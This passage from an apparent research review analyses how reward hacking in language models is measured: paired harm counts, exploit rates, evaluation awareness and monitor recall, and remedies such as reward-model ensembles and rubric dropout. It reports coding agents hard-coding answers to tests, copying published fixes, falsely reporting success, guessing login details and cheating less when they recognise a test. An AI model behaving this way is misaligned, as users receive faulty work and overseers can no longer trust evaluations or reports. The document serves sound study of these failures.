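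Judges also favor answers by position. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset. When each pair is shown in both orders, such verdicts give each policy one win and one loss, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. With that judge, a policy that was better on every prompt would score at most about 61%, and one that was worse on every prompt would score at least about 39%. Swapping the order therefore keeps position bias from favoring either policy, but it also makes both gains and harm look smaller.

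Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove a judge's bias toward longer ones, because the same answer is longer in either position. Experimenters can measure this bias by having the judge compare the starting model's answers with padded copies of them. If the copies win 60% of the time, a policy with equally padded answers has to win more than roughly 60% of the time, not just 50%, before its win rate counts as an improvement.

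## Counting damaged answers and exploits case by case

Mean rewards and win rates average over prompts, so gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before training and 700 after. Training may have changed nothing, or it may have made 200 right answers wrong and 200 wrong answers right. Experimenters have to compare the answers from before and after training question by question to find out.

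### Broken and repaired answers

A paired table sorts the questions by whether the model was right before training and whether it was right after. Gross harm is the share of questions whose answers went from right to wrong, and gross repair is the share whose answers went from wrong to right. Net harm is gross harm minus gross repair, or zero if gross repair is larger. When accuracy is the gold reward, net harm equals harm as defined so far.

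The two accuracy figures put only loose limits on gross harm. If accuracy is a before training and b after, gross harm is at least a − b and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b. With 70% accuracy both times, gross harm could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. For graded rewards, gross harm is the average loss across all answers, counting gains as zero. In the earlier example where 90% of answers gained 0.1 and 10% lost 3, gross harm is 0.30 and gross repair is 0.09.

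Gross harm matters most when the users who lose are not the ones who gain. For example, a clinic that routinely needs some of the 200 broken answers does not benefit from 200 repaired answers about tax law.

However, a model that samples its answers at random will show gross harm even if nobody trains it. If it has a 70% chance of being right on every question, a second run of the same model would break about 210 of the 1,000 answers and repair about 210. The 200 broken answers in the example could therefore be due to chance alone. Experimenters can check this by running the starting model twice and comparing the runs. Net change doesn't have this bias, because random sampling breaks and repairs the same number of answers on average.

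### What the legal model lost

*Better Call Reward*, the legal reasoning study, tested one model on 320 held-out yes-or-no questions before and after training it to write long answers with citations and legal jargon.

| | Right after | Wrong or missing after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 19 | 141 | 160 |
| Wrong or missing before | 4 | 156 | 160 |
| Total | 23 | 297 | 320 |

Accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072. Gross harm was 44.1%, gross repair 1.3% and net harm 42.8%. McNemar's test looks only at the 145 answers that changed and asks how likely so uneven a split would be if each change were equally likely to go either way. The probability is about 8 × 10⁻³⁷. Two runs of the starting model might have differed on up to 80 questions in each direction, but chance can't explain a split of 141 to 4. (The test doesn't cover variation between training runs, and the study had only one.)

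Comparing answers case by case adds little to the averages here, because the drop in accuracy already shows that between 137 and 160 answers were damaged. Separating wrong answers from missing ones is more useful. These counts come from the study's accuracy figures and the share of responses that contained an answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 160 | 23 |
| Wrong | 128 | 12 |
| No answer | 32 | 285 |

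Only 12 responses after training contained a wrong answer, so at least 129 of the 141 broken answers were missing. The instructions asked the model to finish with a line stating yes or no, and responses could be at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The proxy reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. The model learned to fill the available space, and its average response grew from 107 words to 193. Citations and legal terms each became about ten times as common. The proxy reward rose throughout because it did not depend on whether the response contained an answer.

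The study doesn't show whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of space to give one. Testing the trained model with a higher output limit would settle this. If the model then gave answers again, changing that one setting would remove much of the harm.

The size of the harm also depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a right answer is worth 1, a missing answer 0 and a wrong answer −c, the total score goes from 160 − 128c before training to 23 − 12c after. With c = 1, the average per question falls only from 0.10 to 0.03. Above c = 1.18, training improved the score. Such a value is plausible in law, where a confident error can amount to malpractice. But above c = 1.25, the starting model was already worse than one that never answers, so the improvement would come mostly from leaving more questions unanswered.

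### How researchers count exploits

A paired table requires a reliable verdict on each answer. Coding agents, language models that write, run and revise programs on their own, can often influence that verdict. They may pass a test suite by tailoring the program to the tests, changing the tests or finding the answer somewhere they weren't meant to look. Researchers therefore report an exploit rate, the share of tasks on which they catch the model gaming the score.

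One way to count exploits is to set tasks that nobody can pass honestly. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In one version they changed a single expected result, and in another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any pass is an exploit. GPT-5 passed 76% of the single-change tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from public software projects, but 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, which uses programming-contest problems.

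Hidden tests can be used with ordinary tasks. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming projects with visible tests for each feature, then ran hidden tests that combined features. They call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". This is a form of the proxy-gold gap, and it includes honest failure. An agent may produce a program whose features work separately but not together because it cheated or because it couldn't do better. Weaker models had larger gaps, and the worst gaps grew with the size of the project, as one would expect if inability explained much of the difference. But some of the difference clearly came from gaming, including a "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs.

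Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared hidden tests with human review in *EvilGenie*. On 145 clearly stated contest problems, Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4, produced six programs that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. One was a clear exploit, two were honest attempts and three relied on shortcuts that don't work in general. Three other programs with such shortcuts passed both the visible and hidden tests. The agent's two remaining clear exploits failed the visible tests, so a researcher who examined only passing programs would have missed them.

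Researchers can also read the record of what the agent did, usually with a language model reading it first. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs this way in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They counted an exploit only when they had direct evidence of a method, intent and relevance to the grade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, applies a similar approach to training episodes.

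| Source | What counts as an exploit | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Any pass | Impossible tasks with conflicting tests, based on SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% |
| Gabor and colleagues | Answers written in for particular tests | Clearly stated problems | GPT-5: 0.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Confirmed exploit in a passing run | SWE-Bench Pro tasks passed | Fable 5: 73%; Fable 5.1: 11%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 68%; GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
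| Anthropic | Cheating that earned reward | Training episodes in coding | Mythos 5.1: about 0.06% |

The last two rows give rates of 11% and 0.06% for the same underlying model. The rates differ partly because their numerators count different things. Anthropic flagged attempts to cheat in at least 20% of episodes in the environments that recent models shared, but very few of the attempts earned reward. The denominators also differ, since one rate is a share of passed tasks and the other a share of all episodes.

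When the exploit rate is calculated over passed tasks, a task drops out of the calculation if a model stops exploiting it and fails it instead. Fable 5 passed 49 tasks and exploited 36 of them, while Fable 5.1 passed 36 and exploited 4. Fable 5 had exploited 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 no longer passed. Luo and colleagues therefore recalculated Fable 5's rate on the 36 tasks that both models passed and got 67%, so most of the fall to 11% remains. They don't attribute the fall to better behavior, because the test environments may not have given both models the same access to past fixes.

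### Whether the model could have solved the task

An exploit rate doesn't measure how much the exploits reduce the task reward. Suppose the task reward is 1 if the user gets a working program and 0 otherwise, and that an exploit leaves the work undone. The loss then depends on whether the same model could have solved the task honestly.

| | Exploits | Doesn't exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Could solve it honestly | Loses the whole task reward and reports a false success | Solves the task |
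| Could not | Loses no task reward but reports a false success | Fails openly |

Regret, measured against the same model working honestly, is the share of all tasks that fall in the top left cell. If two models each exploit 20% of their tasks, one that could have solved all of those tasks honestly has a regret of 0.20, and one that could have solved none of them has a regret of zero. Harm depends on the starting model, because an exploit breaks an answer only if the starting model solved that task.

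The false report is a separate harm, and it is the same in both rows. A user who is wrongly told that a task succeeded may put a faulty program into service instead of giving the task to someone else. Anthropic measures something close to this by counting training episodes in which the model's final account contradicts what it did. In environments shared with earlier models, the rate was 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6.

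On impossible tasks, every exploit falls in the bottom row by design, so GPT-5's 54% involves no lost task reward. The exploit rate can depend heavily on the row, as results from Gabor and colleagues show. Besides the 145 clear problems, they used nine ambiguous ones, whose tests reject some valid answers. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers to particular tests on one of the clear problems and four of the ambiguous ones. The same agent would therefore have a higher exploit rate on a benchmark with more faulty tasks. Such tasks may be common, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken.

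For ordinary tasks, researchers can estimate the rows by blocking the exploit and rerunning the model. Jain did this for Cursor, which sells a coding agent, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1% of tasks, and in 63% of those passes it had retrieved the published fix instead of working one out. When Jain removed the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell to 73.0%.

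Retrieved fixes therefore account for 54.9% of all tasks, yet removing them lowered the score by only 14.1 points. The values in the table are based on the assumption that the model would again pass the tasks it had solved honestly and fail the ones it had failed.

| Share of all tasks | Retrieved the fix and passed | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Could solve it honestly | 40.8% | 32.2% |
| Could not | 14.1% | 12.9% |

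So about three quarters of the retrieved fixes were for bugs the model could have fixed itself. If the model had solved every task it failed the first time, the top left cell would be 27.9%, still half of the retrieved fixes. Chance differences between runs add some uncertainty, and restricting the internet may also have removed legitimate help.

The 14.1-point drop reflects only exploits on bugs the model couldn't have fixed itself. A model that copied every fix but could have worked them all out would show no drop. Jain infers from newer models' larger drops that they exploit far more often. The drops alone don't establish this, because an older model could have copied just as many fixes for bugs it was able to fix itself.

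A copied fix is an exception to the rule about lost task reward, because it works and a user with that bug would have lost nothing. But copying damages the benchmark, which no longer shows how the model would handle a bug that nobody has fixed.

The audit by Luo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5 had exploited, and at most four of those passes involved a confirmed exploit. A close successor therefore passed at least 20 of the tasks without a confirmed exploit, although this doesn't prove that Fable 5 could have.

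Estimates of ability can become almost useless when nobody knows which row the exploited tasks belong in. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Counting exploits as failures, as if the model could have solved none of those tasks honestly, gave 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes, as if it could have solved all of them, gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the exploited tasks gave 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

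Repairing a task and rerunning it is the obvious remedy, but both steps need care. After Luo and colleagues closed the known route to the answer in one task, a copy of the protected material remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. In another task, three models had all downloaded a reference solution. Each model then had three new attempts with the network blocked, and only one of the nine attempts succeeded. Three failures don't show that a model can't solve a task, since a model with a 50% chance of success would fail all three attempts one time in eight.

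### Exploits as evidence of a disposition

One reply to this accounting is that exploits matter even when they do no damage. On this view, cheating on an impossible test shows what a model will do whenever it can't succeed honestly, and some future task may matter far more than a coding benchmark. Zhong and colleagues treat the pass rate on impossible tasks as a "noiseless proxy" for a model's propensity to cheat.

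The reply is reasonable, but a rate from a single test can't support its prediction about other situations. Small changes to a test can change the rate greatly. On the contest problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 exploited 92% of tasks under a loosely worded prompt and 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the tasks based on SWE-bench, stricter wording lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%, but adding a way to flag the task for a human and quit lowered it to 9%. Much of GPT-5's cheating seems to have depended on having no accepted way to give up. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so the two models may differ in disposition even though their rates without it were similar, at 54% and 50%.

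Newer models also differ in how much they respond to instructions. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic evaluation, telling Claude Mythos Preview not to exploit impossible coding problems cut its hacking rate from 37.5% to 20.0%, while Opus 4.6's rate fell from 45.0% to 37.5%. Hacking that persists after a clear prohibition is stronger evidence of a disposition to hack than hacking without one.

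Researchers also need to know whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If a model cheats less when it knows it is being tested, a low rate on an obvious test may not carry over to real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that developers should report how much this awareness changes behavior, as well as how often it occurs.

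A claim that training caused the disposition needs different evidence. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes cheating on a task the model has been given from learning behavior that a faulty training reward reinforced. A model can cheat on a task without having learned to from a faulty reward, for instance if training with a sound reward made it so persistent that it cheats rather than accept failure. To show that a reward was responsible, researchers would have to compare exploit rates on the same tasks before and after training on it, ideally with a second model trained on a corrected reward.

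Anthropic found that some of its training environments had rewarded guessing login details, then tested whether models also guessed in environments that didn't reward it. Mythos 5.1 guessed in every episode, as did every other released Claude model in the test. Because the models didn't differ, the test can't show how much the faulty environments contributed to this widespread behavior.

Finally, a falling exploit rate is evidence of a better disposition only if the detectors haven't started missing a larger share of exploits. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was overt enough to catch. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, because that model might have learned to hide it. Impossible tasks can be used to test detectors, because every pass is a known exploit. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, language-model monitors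 caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on more complex tasks based on SWE-bench. If the monitors raised no false alarms, a measured exploit rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 11% or 12% on the contest problems, and between 15% and 24% on the others.

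## Which remedies look best under each measure

The simplest way to avoid reward hacking is not to optimize. A developer who keeps the reference policy causes no harm, sees no decline from the peak and adds nothing to the proxy-gold gap, because neither reward changes. But the developer gives up the whole achievable gain, which counts as regret. Since not optimizing takes no effort, any remedy recommended for its low harm, small decline or small gap has to be compared with it.

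### What each measure would choose

Suppose the achievable gain is 1.6 and a developer can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Proxy gain | Peak gold gain | Final gold gain | Decline | Gap | Regret | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Steady improvement | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| High peak, then collapse | 3.0 | 1.4 | −2.0 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
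| Garbled answers | −2.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The policy that collapses ranks best by peak, and the reference policy ranks best by decline. The garbled answers rank best by gap, because the proxy scores them even lower than the gold model does. The reference policy and the steadily improving policy tie on harm. Other measures can also rank an unhelpful policy well. For example, a coding agent that attempts nothing has an exploit rate of zero.

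Regret makes the sensible choice here, but it can also favor a gamble. Suppose a fifth method ends at 1.5 in nine training runs out of ten and at −4 in the tenth. Its average gain is 0.95, so its average regret is 0.65, slightly better than the steady policy's 0.7. Its average harm is 0.4. (An experimenter who averaged the gold rewards first and calculated harm from the average would report none.)

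Adding the measures together doesn't solve this, because someone has to decide how much to weigh harm against missed gain. If the score is regret plus w times harm, the gamble beats the steady policy only when w is below 0.125. The developers of a medical chatbot and a slogan-brainstorming tool could reasonably choose different values of w, and so rank the same two methods differently.

Papers on remedies rarely report starting, peak and final gold rewards along with a benchmark. Final gold rewards are still enough to rank methods by regret when the methods share a starting policy, and a run with no decline in gold reward can't have done harm.

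### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines several reward models, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score (worst-case optimization), and the average minus λ times the variance among the five scores (uncertainty-weighted optimization).

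Suppose four of the proxies give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give another answer 1.5. The first answer ranks higher by average score, 2 to 1.5, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 1.5 to 1. The second also ranks higher under uncertainty weighting with λ = 0.5, because the first answer's variance of 4 reduces its score to 0. If all five proxies had mistakenly given the first answer a 6, it would have ranked higher under every rule.

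The main experiments used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, proxies with 44 million and a gold model with 7 billion. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels. The gold score did not decline under either conservative rule, but it did under simple averaging with flipped labels.

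In these results, the conservative ensembles ended with a higher gold score than a single proxy. Unlike the single proxy, they never declined, so they did no harm. The size of their regret is unknown because Coste and colleagues had no policy trained on the gold reward to compare them with. The reported percentages measure extra gain only if the starting policy's gold score is zero.

The measures disagree in the reinforcement learning runs. There, the conservative rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only in combination with a small KL penalty, of 0.01. A single proxy also stopped declining, but it needed a penalty of 0.2 and lost a lot of gold reward as a result. Judged by decline, the two approaches are equally good, and nobody would bother to train five reward models. Judged by final level, the ensemble clearly wins. A heavy penalty moves the developer toward keeping the reference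 policy, with the same merits and the same cost. (Gao and colleagues had found no benefit from a KL penalty at equal divergence.)

The proxy-gold gap can't show which rule for combining scores works best, because each rule creates a different proxy. Subtracting the variance lowers the combined score wherever the individual proxies disagree, so it can shrink the gap even if the answers stay the same. The variance among the proxies is more informative. With flipped labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the average of the five proxies, but only about 20% under uncertainty weighting. Optimizing the average evidently led the policy toward answers that only some of the proxies overrated.

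Shared errors are the main weakness of ensembles. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent because every member made similar mistakes. Ensembles generalized better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, as the five proxies of Coste and colleagues did. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an earlier study by Gleave and Irving, in which disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to their errors, partly because all of them came from one language model.

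Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation ensembles need. One approach gives the members a shared network but separate final layers. This probably makes shared errors more common, and *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own small adapters resisted hacking better than members with only their own final layers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the ensemble's rules with a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer.

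A more recent test was less favorable to ensembles. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) compared an ensemble with their own method in a language-model experiment. The ensemble improved on the reference policy, so it passed when judged by harm, but its final level was only slightly better than the reference policy's.

### Pessimistic best-of-n

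Best-of-n can also be made more cautious with a single reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. Their method subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy score and picks the answer with the highest result.

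The researchers drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared the reward model alone, the familiarity score alone ("pessimism only") and the two combined. The gold reward was whether the answer was correct. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows accuracy in percent.

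| | GSM8K: peak → final | MATH-500: peak → final | BigBench-Hard: peak → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Pessimism only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Combined | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combined method has the highest peak and final accuracy, but pessimism alone has a smaller decline, at 1.0 points compared with 1.5. The order by decline switched in a second GSM8K experiment that varied the weight on pessimism, where the best combination declined by 1.1 points and pessimism alone by 1.5. The combined method still had the higher final accuracy, at 81.0% compared with 79.8%.

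On the two harder benchmarks, selecting by pessimism alone does best by peak, final level and decline. This method ignores the reward model's score and picks the most familiar-looking answer, so using the score made selection worse on those questions.

Yu and colleagues plot the accuracy of a single draw but don't list it in the main results, so any harm has to be inferred. With one draw there is nothing to select, so all three methods start at the same accuracy, which can't be higher than the lowest of their peaks. On GSM8K, the starting accuracy is therefore at most 79.3%. Pessimism alone and the combined method both ended above that, so neither did harm. By the same reasoning, pessimism alone did no harm on the other two benchmarks. The combined method's final accuracies on those two benchmarks, and the reward model's on all three, are too low to rule out harm this way.

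The paper's largest headline figure, a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, compares the combined method's peak with the reward model's final level (82.6/71.5). This evaluates the method at its best n and the baseline at its worst. The improvement is 13.4% when comparing final levels and 4.2% when comparing peaks.

According to Yu and colleagues, the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues keeps accuracy from falling as n grows but seldom beats ordinary best-of-n at its best n. The method would therefore rank first if remedies were compared by how much accuracy declines, but it might only tie with ordinary best-of-n if they were compared by peak accuracy.

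### Rubric dropout

For open-ended tasks, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. A policy can learn stock phrases or layouts that satisfy the same general criteria on every prompt. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on the steps when that criterion is missing. The judge scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

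The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the proxy judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied the gold score on two separate tests, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table gives gold scores in percent for the 8-billion-parameter models. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| | HealthBench-Hard peak | Late average | Fall | ResearchQA peak | Late average | Fall |
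|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 3.0 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 17.1 |
| 30% dropout | 30.9 | 29.2 | 1.7 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 12.6 |
| 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 1.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 12.4 |

Dropout mostly limits the decline and raises the peak only slightly. Averaged across both tests, three model sizes and two dropout rates, it raised the late average by 2.9 points and the peak by 0.9. Most of the decline on ResearchQA remained with dropout.

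Some of these differences may be due to chance, since nearly every figure comes from one training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout on the medical task, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. One run had a late average of 26.2%, three points above the run without dropout, and the other had 23.1%, which is no improvement. The 3.1-point gap between the two runs is larger than every gain from dropout on HealthBench-Hard. The evidence from ResearchQA is stronger, because the gains there reached 7 points.

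A remedy that raises the final level doesn't always reduce the decline. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on ResearchQA, 30% dropout raised the late average from 34.4% to 36.8%, but it also raised the peak from 50.3% to 53.6%. The fall from the peak was larger with dropout, at 16.8 points against 15.9, so dropout looks worse if judged only by the decline.

Ranking the remedies by the gap between the two judges' scores changes the order again. On HealthBench-Hard, 40% dropout had a slightly higher late gold score than no dropout (28.5% against 28.2%) but a wider gap (41.3 points against 40.3). With 60% dropout, the proxy judge wrongly credited fewer criteria than with no dropout, but the gold score was lower. POW3R, a rival method that gives more weight to the criteria on which sampled answers differ, had the lowest gold score of all the runs but a slightly smaller gap than no dropout.

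Yang and colleagues don't tabulate the starting model's scores, so we don't know whether any run ended below its start. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter run without dropout finished at about 46%, and the two dropout runs at roughly 51% to 53%. If the starting model scored 40%, none of the runs did harm. If it scored 50%, the run without dropout did harm and the dropout runs improved on the start. If it scored 55%, all three runs did harm, and dropout only reduced it. Evaluating the starting model once would show which case applies.

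Keeping an early checkpoint is a strong alternative to dropout. The run without dropout reached 67.5% on ResearchQA at about step 200, ten points above the best late average with dropout. A developer who checks the gold score every 20 steps, as the researchers did, could keep that checkpoint. The gold judge costs 20 times as much per token as the proxy judge, which makes it too expensive as a training reward but not for occasional checks. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't make such checks, or who also wants its slightly higher peak score.

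### Early stopping

The stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* prevented every decline in true reward on the paper's artificial problems, and therefore all harm. If optimization has diminishing returns and the assumed limit θ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards is correct, the rule picks the checkpoint with the highest guaranteed true reward.

Early stopping looks less favorable when measured by regret. In the 80.7% of cases where full training produced no decline, stopping earlier could only match full training or do worse. It can do worse because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle θ, although only one of them is the actual reward.

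The paper also proves a limit on regret. Suppose both rewards have length 1 and make an angle θ. Then

regret ≤ D − d cos θ,

where d is the distance the policy has moved and D is the largest distance between any two policies. Both distances compare how often the policies take each action in each situation. If training stops immediately, d is 0 and the limit is D, which is true of every policy and so says nothing. With D = 1 and θ = 30 degrees, a policy that has moved 0.5 has a regret of at most 0.57, and one that has moved the full distance has a regret of at most 0.13. The guarantee is weakest when the rule stops early.

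The formula also treats all movement as movement in the proxy's direction. This is accurate until the policy reaches a limit on how often it can take some action and has to change direction. After that, the true regret can exceed the stated bound.

### Guarantees against harm

Other theorems compare the optimized policy with the reference policy instead of the best one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy, then

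[J(π) − J(π₀)] / σ ≥ (1/r) × { [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀)] / σ̂ − √[(1 − r²) χ²] }.

The left side is the realised gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The first term in the braces is the proxy gain, measured in the proxy's own standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average ratio of new frequency to old frequency, taken over what the new policy does, minus 1. The theorem requires that the new policy do only things the reference policy sometimes does.

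The bound is positive, and so rules out harm, when the standardized proxy gain exceeds √[(1 − r²) χ²]. With a higher correlation r, the policy can move further for a given proxy gain before the bound stops ruling out harm. The threshold is 44% of √χ² at r = 0.9 and 87% at r = 0.5.

Wahi's model with five possible answers, where r is about 0.93, illustrates the theorem. The table covers policies that always return the same answer, and all figures are in standard deviations.

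| Policy | Proxy gain | Penalty | Lower bound on true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | 1.52 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.74 |
| Always d | 1.89 | 1.94 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| Always e | 2.13 | 5.20 | −3.30 | −0.61 |

The theorem certifies that answer c, the best one, is an improvement. It can't certify d, which would also be an improvement, or e, which does harm, so a negative bound is not evidence of harm. In the example where the proxy is the gold reward plus equal noise, the bound is positive only up to best-of-12, even though more draws always help.

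Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective by maximizing the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The reference policy scores zero on the bound, so a policy that truly maximizes the bound can't score lower or do harm. But the reference policy itself satisfies this guarantee, and the theorem places no limit on regret. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that guaranteeing an improvement is difficult in general.

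Liu and colleagues derive a tighter bound. If p is the standardized proxy gain, the standardized true gain is at least

r p − √[(1 − r²)(χ² − p²)].

For the policy that always returns c, this bound gives 0.79 instead of 0.73. It is positive under the same condition, so it certifies the same policies as harmless but gives them a higher guarantee. Both bounds require a good estimate of the divergence and an estimate of the correlation with a true reward that nobody can observe directly. Liu and colleagues found that the network the earlier method used to estimate the divergence was undertrained, and that the resulting policies still visited situations the reference policy never reached, where the theorem doesn't apply.

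*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reaches a similar guarantee by collecting more feedback. Its method trains a policy on a hand-written proxy, collects comparisons between that policy's behavior and the reference policy's, learns a correction to the proxy, and repeats. Under the paper's assumptions, once a round of correction leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. If it were worse, the comparisons would favor the reference policy, and the corrected reward would have to match them. The trained policy would then no longer be optimal under the corrected reward, so training would change it.

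The assumptions are strong. The comparisons must be noiseless and cover every pair of possible behaviors, people must judge behavior by how far it falls short of optimal decisions, and training must find the best policy for each corrected reward. The guarantee again allows a policy that only matches the reference.

The same paper proves a regret bound for a variant that explores more widely. Total regret over T rounds grows roughly with √T, so average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The bound doesn't rule out harm in the early rounds, when policies may be far worse than the reference. It also doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, which omitted the extra exploration.

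In those experiments, the method beat the reference policy in all four environments. The plots put the reference policy at 0 and a policy trained on the true reward at 1, so they show regret and harm on one scale. But they cut off everything below −1, which hides how severe the other methods' worst failures were. In the glucose simulator, training much longer on the repaired reward eventually worsened performance.

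### The remedies compared

The table shows the better option in each comparison. It compares remedies only within the same experiment, since nobody has tested ensembles, pessimism and dropout from the same starting model. "Unknown" means the published figures aren't enough to tell which option is better.

| Comparison | Final level, and so regret | Decline from the peak | Proxy-gold gap | Harm | Order |
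|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy or steady improvement | Improvement | Reference | Reference | Tie at zero | Changes |
| Conservative ensemble or single proxy, best-of-n | Ensemble | Ensemble | Not comparable | Zero for ensemble, unknown for single proxy | Holds where known |
| Ensemble with small KL penalty or single proxy with large one | Ensemble | Tie | Not comparable | Tie at zero | Changes to a tie |
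| Combined method or pessimism only, GSM8K | Combined | Unclear, experiments disagree | Unknown | Tie at zero | No verdict on decline |
| Combined method or pessimism only, harder benchmarks | Pessimism only | Pessimism only | Unknown | Zero for pessimism only, unknown for combined | Holds where known |
| 50% rubric dropout or none, 8B models | Dropout | Dropout | Dropout | Unknown | Holds where known |
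| 30% rubric dropout or none, 1.7B model, ResearchQA | Dropout | No dropout | Dropout | Unknown | Changes |
| 40% rubric dropout or none, 8B model, HealthBench-Hard | Dropout, narrowly | Dropout or tie | No dropout | Unknown | Changes |
| Stopping rule or full training, artificial problems | Full training at least ties in 80.7% of cases | Stopping rule | Unknown | Zero for stopping rule, unknown for full training | Changes |
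| Best regularized policy or none, Laidlaw and colleagues | Regularized | Unknown | Unknown | Regularized | Holds where known |
| Reward repair or reference policy | Repair | Unknown | Unknown | Tie at zero | Changes to a tie |
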